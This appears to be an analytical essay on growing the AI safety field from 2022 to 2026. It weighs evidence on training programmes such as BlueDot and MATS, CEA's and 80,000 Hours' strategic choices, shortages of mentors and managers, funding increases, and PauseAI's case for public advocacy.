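BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* estimates that 20 of the 123 students working on AI safety would not be doing so if they hadn't taken the course, and that the course sped up another 85. The estimates are based on students' survey replies in 2024 and the career plans they had described in 2022. They imply that fewer than one in five of the 105 new entrants came in because of the course. That would still be very good value. At £440 for each of 342 students, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each extra person in the field. The estimate of 20 is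 weak because people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and alumni may feel they owe their teachers some credit.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours made a simpler calculation for BlueDot's courses as a whole. It put the number of alumni in full-time AI safety roles at nearly 1,000, out of more than 7,000 people reached. It assumed that the courses had made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to work in AI safety, which implies that BlueDot's team of seven added nearly 100 people to the field.

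80,000 Hours offered the 10% as a cautious assumption, and the number of careers changes in proportion to it. An effect of 2% would give 20 careers. If BlueDot's estimate for the 2022 class (20 out of 123, or 16%) held for everybody, the number would be about 160. None of these figures accounts for who else would have had the jobs. A graduate who takes a post that another applicant would have filled adds only the difference between their work and that applicant's, although 80,000 Hours thinks that difference is often large.

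The 1,000 figure is also uncertain. In 2025, when BlueDot had trained 5,000 people, it counted about 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs". If 80,000 Hours was counting the same thing a year later, the number of graduates in these jobs hadn't risen even though BlueDot had trained another 2,000 people. More likely, the earlier count also included biosecurity jobs. BlueDot now claims on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. That is a higher share than either count implies, and the page doesn't define an impactful role.

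### MATS looks for people who run experiments

MATS was much harder to get into than BlueDot, which had accepted 76% of applicants for its January 2022 course. MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks and the skills take years to learn, so it preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". This makes it even harder to credit the training for good results from its alumni, since people that close to being researchers might have learned the rest elsewhere.

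In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others for MATS. The interviews were anonymous and lasted between half an hour and two hours. The team began by checking a common claim that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders, and found it only partly true. To describe what employers wanted, they divided workers into three types. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and learns from the results. A Connector originates research directions, using theory to decide which experiments are worth doing. An Amplifier knows enough about the research to be useful in it but mainly manages people and communicates.

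| Employer or funder | First choice | Second choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | Growing teams need managers |
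| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | Promising directions already exist and need more work |

Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small organisations did. Outside academia, hardly anyone was looking for another Connector, yet many MATS applicants hoped to be one. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Connectors are also slow to train and hard to recognise. Most interviewees thought it took weeks of conversation with several experts to identify a good one, whereas a CV and a timed coding test reveal a good deal about an Iterator.

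As a result, MATS decided to favour Iterators in its intake, because they are easier to find, train and place, and often learn to do a Connector's work with experience. It also decided to avoid selection rules that screened out Amplifiers. For the Connectors it did admit, it would treat the programme as a residency, giving them regular contact with experienced people and putting less weight on what they produced in ten weeks.

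The decision about Iterators is relevant to Habryka's later complaint that many MATS participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Yams and colleagues observed that Iterators, early in their careers, may be content to work on something because they have heard it is useful. Selecting for them should raise coding scores, as Kidd reported. It may well also admit more participants who have not thought hard about the danger, so Kidd and Habryka could both be right about the same cohorts.

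One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The comparison is fair, because most small organisations in the study had formed around the ideas of a single Connector, so a serious need for Connectors might never appear as a vacancy. Yams and colleagues replied that they had deliberately said little about founding organisations because the answer depended on broader strategy. That left part of the case for MATS unsupported, since Kidd had answered fears of a job shortage in 2023 partly by pointing to alumni who founded organisations. MATS has since offered a stream, led by BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, for people starting AI safety companies or ambitious field-building projects.

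Another reader expected diminishing returns, and argued that if a hundred people already work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), another hundred Iterators will find less to do. Yams answered that interviewees had asked for things like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers and one or two Connectors, and that their different lines of research could take on far more people if there were managers for them. Someone from Anthropic's interpretability team added that managers were the team's most important vacancy and that the study undervalued research engineers.

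These preferences reflected the field's needs at the time, and the interviewees disagreed about what it would need later. The study covered only technical work because the team did not think it had enough information from governance organisations. MATS could use the study to decide which researchers to train, but not to judge whether Elmore and MIRI were right that the effort should go elsewhere.

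### CEA declines to become an AI organisation

CEA had to decide whether to keep promoting EA at all or to put AI safety first. In August 2023, 41 of the 45 EA leaders invited to the Meta Coordination Forum filled in a survey on the future of EA. On average, they wanted 47% of EA's resources over the next five years to go to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to helping people in the near term and 12% to helping animals. Respondents answered in a hurry and disagreed widely, so the averages are rough.

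The same people wanted AI safety to depend less on EA. On a scale where 7 meant strong agreement, they gave 5.7 to the statement that AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA. They gave 5.4 both to keeping EA ideas out of most AI safety outreach and to having separate student groups for EA and AI safety at the top 20 universities. But they were close to neutral (4.5) on promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas, and leaned against replacing all the big EA conferences with ones about particular causes (3.1). Three of them worried that EA was shifting too far towards AI safety.

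CEA was looking for a new chief executive, and its board was open to a change of direction. CEA hired Zach Robinson, who had been invited to the forum and started in February 2024. That August, he announced that CEA would stay "principles-first", promoting EA's way of choosing problems above any single cause. "EA is not AI safety", he wrote. He named four principles: helping more people matters more than helping fewer; people should seek the truth instead of defending their own ideas; help should go where it is most needed, however distant the recipients; and limited time and money force choices.

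Robinson mainly argued that the principles reach people whom a single cause would miss, and he used himself as an example. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, which he regarded as a delusion of privileged technologists in the Bay Area. He changed his mind only after working at Open Philanthropy and spending many hours with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave away a tenth of their income. He also thought a community without a fixed cause could respond better to new problems, such as whether digital minds can suffer, and that its members learned from each other. For instance, AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to pressure companies.

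One conversion is weak evidence, and Robinson's other figure adds little. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents in EA said their top-ranked cause had changed since they joined. That shows people in EA do change their minds, but not that CEA caused it or that a group devoted to AI safety would have recruited fewer of them. Robinson conceded that a scandal in one part of a large community can hurt the others, and that concentrating on one cause builds expertise. He wanted both multi-cause and single-cause organisations to exist.

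Under its principles-first approach, CEA still gave some causes more attention than others. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of main-stage content covered topics common to every cause. Of the remainder, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. CEA also helped run two summits on existential security, and in 2024 it devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. Robinson expected AI safety to keep receiving more attention than any other cause, though he sometimes worried that the emphasis went too far.

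Robinson explained that staff favoured work on existential risk, and that most of CEA's money came from an Open Philanthropy team concerned with catastrophic risks. He would have felt wrong spending that money on a conference purely about animals. CEA also deferred to well-informed people in the movement, which Robinson worried could become circular. CEA could cite surveys of the Meta Coordination Forum to justify a focus on existential risk, then invite more people who worked on existential risk to the next forum. The figures fit his worry, since the leaders surveyed in 2023 had wanted about 65% of resources to go to existential risks of all kinds, and almost exactly the same share of cause-specific talks covered those risks.

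Robinson described the policy as a continuation of what CEA had always done, but he had also found that long-serving staff did not agree on what "principles-first" meant. One reader found the principles too vague to show what CEA would do differently. Others objected to his remark that the community was CEA's team and not its customers. A former employee replied to one of these critics that CEA exists to advance an idea, not to serve the people who hold it. A member of the founding team of EA Global, CEA's main conference series, answered that much of CEA's power came from people in EA trusting it to act for them.

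In March 2025, Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, restated CEA's policy of being principles-first "rather than becoming an AI org", and wrote that it would now try to make EA grow. In 2024, when BlueDot was expanding fastest relative to its size, CEA had deliberately put growing EA aside while it cut spending by 24% and hired more than 20 people. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in spring 2025, CEA replied that it agreed about the importance of AI risk but still thought the best thing it could do was get more people using EA's principles. *CEA is growing again* reports that CEA's programmes have since returned to growth and that it plans a larger push to grow EA as a whole from 2027.

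William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, supported the "principles-first" policy, but in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) he suspected that some people might be using it as cover for promoting the same mix of causes as before. He wanted EA to make the whole transition to a world with AGI a major part of its identity, including problems that AI safety usually leaves out, while keeping room for other causes.

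## 2025 to 2026: too few mentors, and calls for a mass movement

In spring 2025, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours announced that it would devote its new work to helping the transition to AGI go well, a change CEA had declined to make. 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first but still researched careers in many other areas. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They wanted to influence how it was developed before governments and companies settled on laws and norms.

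80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unconnected with AI, do less to build the EA community, and set a higher standard for listing jobs outside AI. Its old articles would stay online. It accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected, called the decision a bet, and hoped somebody would start a separate careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It would judge new material by how much it helped AI go better, so some work on pandemics and nuclear weapons still qualified.

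One critic liked 80,000 Hours' new work on AI but wanted it under a new name, because the organization had spent thirteen years earning search rankings and trust, and no small project could soon replace it as a way into other causes. Even if transformative AI was five years away, the critic argued, the world would need nuclear and biosecurity experts in the meantime, whether or not those experts believed the forecast. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the main question was how to use the existing staff and website, and that the website did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. The staff member conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of the traditional audience and so reduce 80,000 Hours' effect on AI. It may also miss people like CEA's Zach Robinson, who came to AI safety through people who shared his other values.

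Also in 2025, William MacAskill proposed widening EA's mission to include the risk of a small group using AI to seize power, the welfare of AI systems, AI persuasion and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly outside its established causes for now, rising to 30% or more. His main reason was that these other problems were neglected. Technical safety already had MATS, other fellowships and very high salaries at some employers, while newcomers had almost no way to start working on the others.

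MacAskill acknowledged that the main difficulty with his proposal was the lack of organisations for people to join, so most of those interested would have to follow other careers and switch later. His case is also weaker for anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since they would put preventing it first. He thought EA would now gain more from making better use of its people and money than from adding to them, partly because short timelines left less time for recruitment to produce results.

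### Employers want people who need no supervision

Technical safety had plenty of newcomers but few people to supervise them. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that a shortage of senior researchers was holding back hiring. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so even organisations with money to spend hired very selectively. They wanted people who could work independently almost at once. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from someone whose judgment they knew. Some large organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval for more posts.

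This makes fellowships valuable to employers as long trials, but some interviewees found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Governance employers, of whom MATS interviewed fewer, complained that many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, and thought candidates could learn this only by working in it.

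AI was making junior researchers harder to place. Juniors often accepted badly designed code from AI agents that senior engineers would notice, and somebody else had to rewrite it. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who come up with research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

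In 2024 MATS decided to favour Iterators, who run those experiments, and employers still mostly wanted them in late 2025. A programme that trains people for today's vacancies could therefore be preparing them for jobs that will soon become scarcer. Connectors take much longer to develop, so a programme that waits for employers to advertise for them will probably start too late. But these are forecasts based on a small set of interviews. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study's predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

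MATS responded in 2026 by expanding and recruiting more experienced people. It moved to three fellowships a year, and in August it opened a residency that will support up to 30 experienced researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. The first residents start in early 2027. Some will be established academics or engineers moving into AI safety, who could become supervisors sooner than recent graduates could. Thirty a year is small compared with the more than 630 researchers MATS had supported by then, by its own count, up from the 446 fellows in its four-year figures. AI companies can also supply mentors. OpenAI started a safety fellowship in September 2026, with its staff as mentors.

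### Two thousand fellows and too few managers

The estimate that fellowships would train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 comes from an April post by Kairos and Constellation, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. The original range was 2,000 to 2,500, so some accounts give the higher number. The estimate covers 20 very different programmes, from MATS to part-time remote projects. It is based on public and private information and extrapolated from data up to late 2024.

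According to the same post, about seven other programmes would train around 300 people for work outside research. Not all of them would be generalists, meaning people who can run a programme, manage a team or start an organisation, because the programmes included fellowships for journalists and for policy staff in Washington and Brussels. Kairos and Constellation thought the existing routes into field-building led to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

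Hiring results are better evidence of a shortage than the ratio of about seven to one, because a field may need seven researchers for every organiser. The post put the existing workforce at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so the new intake was about as lopsided as the existing field. When organisations advertised research jobs, they attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs often drew hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people with the required commitment, competence and knowledge of AI safety. 80,000 Hours gives a similar example of a policy institute that received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few from qualified people for a job helping to run it.

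These are anecdotes from organisations the two groups know, and the post also advertised their new programme for generalists. Kairos and Constellation said that organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but struggle to fill jobs such as programme manager, which require enough knowledge of AI safety to recognise a good opportunity.

In the discussion of their 2024 study, yams and colleagues estimated that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. At that ratio, employers would need roughly 200 to 400 managers to hire all 2,000 fellows, or 250 to 500 if there were 2,500 fellows. By McAleese's count, the whole technical field had only about 600 people in 2025.

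The true number is probably lower. Some fellows will attend a second programme, return to a degree, take a job elsewhere or start an organisation, and some existing managers can take on more staff. If employers hired one fellow in five, they would need 40 to 80 managers. They would promote many of these from among their existing researchers, who would then have less time for research. But this covers only one year's fellows, and if they stay, their managers will have no room for the next year's. The calculation also assumes that organisations can pay everyone, and that managing people is the same as teaching them to do research. The figure of 5 to 10 comes from a remark in a forum discussion, and nobody seems to have tested it.

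### The case for building capacity faster

If the field lacks managers and organisers, it could recruit more of them. Asya Bergal, who works on what Coefficient Giving calls capacity-building, argued in March 2026 that many people whom research and policy organisations were about to hire would achieve more by starting or joining a field-building organisation. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution. This works only if people can reliably change each other's careers, and Bergal's main evidence that they can is the survey in which 60% of respondents credited a specific field-building project.

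That survey dates from 2023, so it cannot measure the programmes' recent growth. One strength is that it asked people to name the four most important influences on their careers without offering a list, so they could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". University groups appeared in 25% of answers, 80,000 Hours in 20%, and the EA Global and EAGx conferences in 12%. But the 60% counts only programmes that Bergal's team was funding, and one purpose of the survey was to evaluate the team's grants. The respondents were already doing work the team valued or were likely to do it, and were not a sample of everyone who had attended a programme.

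Bergal also asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, for his opinion. Shlegeris did not know how many researchers could start a good field-building organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He also thought MATS had done at least about as much for technical safety research as Redwood had by doing research directly.

The main objection is that beginners may not have enough time to become useful. One reader guessed that perhaps half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems' research ability, and favoured putting less effort into recruiting beginners now. Another answered that most of the field's value comes from helping people understand the situation, which depends less on years of research experience. Bergal replied that many people become useful within a year. Kairos used to think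 its best participants took one to three years to contribute. It now thinks they take five to nine months, largely because people feel more urgency and are willing to leave a degree or a good job. This estimate covers only the most promising people, roughly the top tenth in SPAR, Kairos's largest research programme, so it is a poor guide to the average beginner.

By 2026, lack of money was a weaker reason for caution than it had been after FTX's collapse. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, while Longview Philanthropy expected its giving to rise from $60 million to $350 million. By early September, Kairos had announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Its staff had grown from three in January to twelve by the time of the announcement, and it wanted eighteen by the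 end of the year. Applications to SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones had also grown, though more slowly.

Kairos had also run the first Generator Residency with Constellation, which brought 27 generalists to Berkeley over the summer. BlueDot widened its small grants to cover events and recruitment as well as computing costs for research projects. Field-builders were responding to the shortage, but it is unclear whether they moved too fast. One reader congratulated Kairos but warned that it was pursuing many new directions at once and should be ready to dismiss people if it grew into something its leaders could not steer.

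### Does the field need more founders?

Ryan Kidd of MATS had already made the case for founders in late 2025. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd discussed making the field 10 to 100 times bigger in eight years. At 1.25-fold a year, it would grow only about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require about 1.33-fold a year, and hundredfold growth about 1.78-fold. Kidd thought the main constraint was a lack of new organisations and training programmes, and that the field discouraged founders by giving researchers more status and better pay.

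Oliver Habryka of Lightcone agreed that more people should found organisations but rejected most of the argument. If the aim were only to employ more people, he replied, the big AI companies could already absorb them. He added that customers abandon a company that makes something useless, but founders in AI safety get no comparable signal when their project is useless or harmful. He therefore wanted founders who had shown their own understanding of the problem in public writing, or who had spent a long time with a mentor who had done so. Otherwise he expected many to end up selling AI companies the simulated tasks they use to train models, which he thought would probably make things worse.

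Kidd knew of only two companies of that kind that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations promoting it. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count is reassuring only if the 150 are doing good, which the two also disagreed about. When Kidd listed seven new organisations as promising, Habryka was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest. But Kidd agreed that would-be founders should publish their plans so that others could criticise them.

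In autumn 2026 MATS added a ten-week track for founders and field-builders. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that there are more promising ideas than people to lead them, and that money is arriving faster than organisations can use it. In the stream run by BlueDot's chief executive, fellows spend the first one or two weeks deciding what to do and the rest doing it, with regular feedback. Habryka would presumably think two weeks far too short, unless the fellows had already done years of thinking.

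### Politicians without a constituency

More researchers and better organisations would not help much if governments refused to act on their advice. One reader asked Kairos whether training more safety researchers might make matters worse by letting companies move faster, when the real constraint was political work. A similar view lay behind Holly Elmore's 2023 case for protest and MIRI's shift to policy, and by 2026 an international campaign group was arguing for it in more detail.

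The group, PauseAI, is separate from PauseAI US, which Elmore founded. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. It argues that a politician could hear an excellent briefing on AI risk, believe it and still do nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her government is courting and none of her voters have written to her about it. Six months of letters from constituents might lead her to act, while a better briefing would not. PauseAI reported that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told its Brussels conference in February 2026 that she agreed but needed more public support.

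One politician's remark is weak evidence, because politicians may also ask for public support as a polite way to refuse. PauseAI admits that countries have agreed to moratoria without an organised constituency, as with human cloning, but argues that companies and states have much stronger reasons to keep developing AI. It does not claim that public pressure would be enough. A treaty would also need expert agreement and a technical plan that is ready to use, and PauseAI leaves most of that work to others.

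In late 2025, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credited private influence with contributing to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. But President Trump had since rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. Meanwhile, a pro-AI political fund had launched with more than $100 million. A public movement might have made these gains harder to reverse, though the climate movement has drawn large crowds for years and governments still reverse its gains.

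PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years, had groups in more than 15 countries, and had drawn 300 people to a London march that it called the largest AI safety protest so far. Kairos's grant alone is worth about 125 times as much per year as PauseAI spent. PauseAI argues that it is neglected, and the gap makes it look that way, but the gap also means that nobody has tested whether its approach works at scale. In mid-2026 PauseAI had only enough money to last until October.

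In spring 2026 Transformer blamed insularity for the small crowds at AI protests. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men with rather esoteric signs. Yet an NBC poll had found that American voters were, on balance, more negative about AI than about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When an earlier survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, their main complaints included that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, wanted campaigners to start with jobs, children and data centres because he thought the people most affected would fight hardest.

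Anton Leicht, the commentator who had argued against building a movement, feared that this would draw attention away from the risk of extinction. He argued that people rally for data-centre bans and child-safety laws, which may do little about dangerous AI, and that a badly run movement could waste the field's expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, expected an alliance with broader anti-AI groups to attract passionate people who misunderstood the problem. McCoy replied that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, and that whichever groups had organised would shape the laws.

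A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic supports both Leicht and McCoy. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A coalition that follows its members' priorities might therefore drop it, as Leicht fears, while a movement about extinction alone may stay too small to matter. PauseAI holds its chapters to a single demand. They must accept a common charter, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. This might keep the message consistent, but it gives up some of the breadth McCoy wants.

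A charter can't eliminate the risk of violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that frightened and angry people need an organised, peaceful outlet. Someone who shares Leicht's doubts could conclude instead that spreading the alarm more widely will reach more unstable people, and one attack is too little evidence to show which view is right.

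Support for slowing AI development had reached some powerful institutions by mid-2026. PauseAI pointed to Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which was about AI and human dignity, and to Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, though it did not claim to have caused either. Historical precedents are not much help to people who expect AGI within a few years. The British campaign against the slave trade, which gives hope to PauseAI UK's leader, Joseph Miller, took twenty years from the founding of its main committee in 1787 to the Act that banned the trade.

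To grow faster than that, PauseAI wants each local organiser to train the next ones, so that central staff don't have to recruit everyone. It believes that plenty of people are willing to help and that its growth is limited by its capacity to absorb and train them. Research employers had told MATS something similar.
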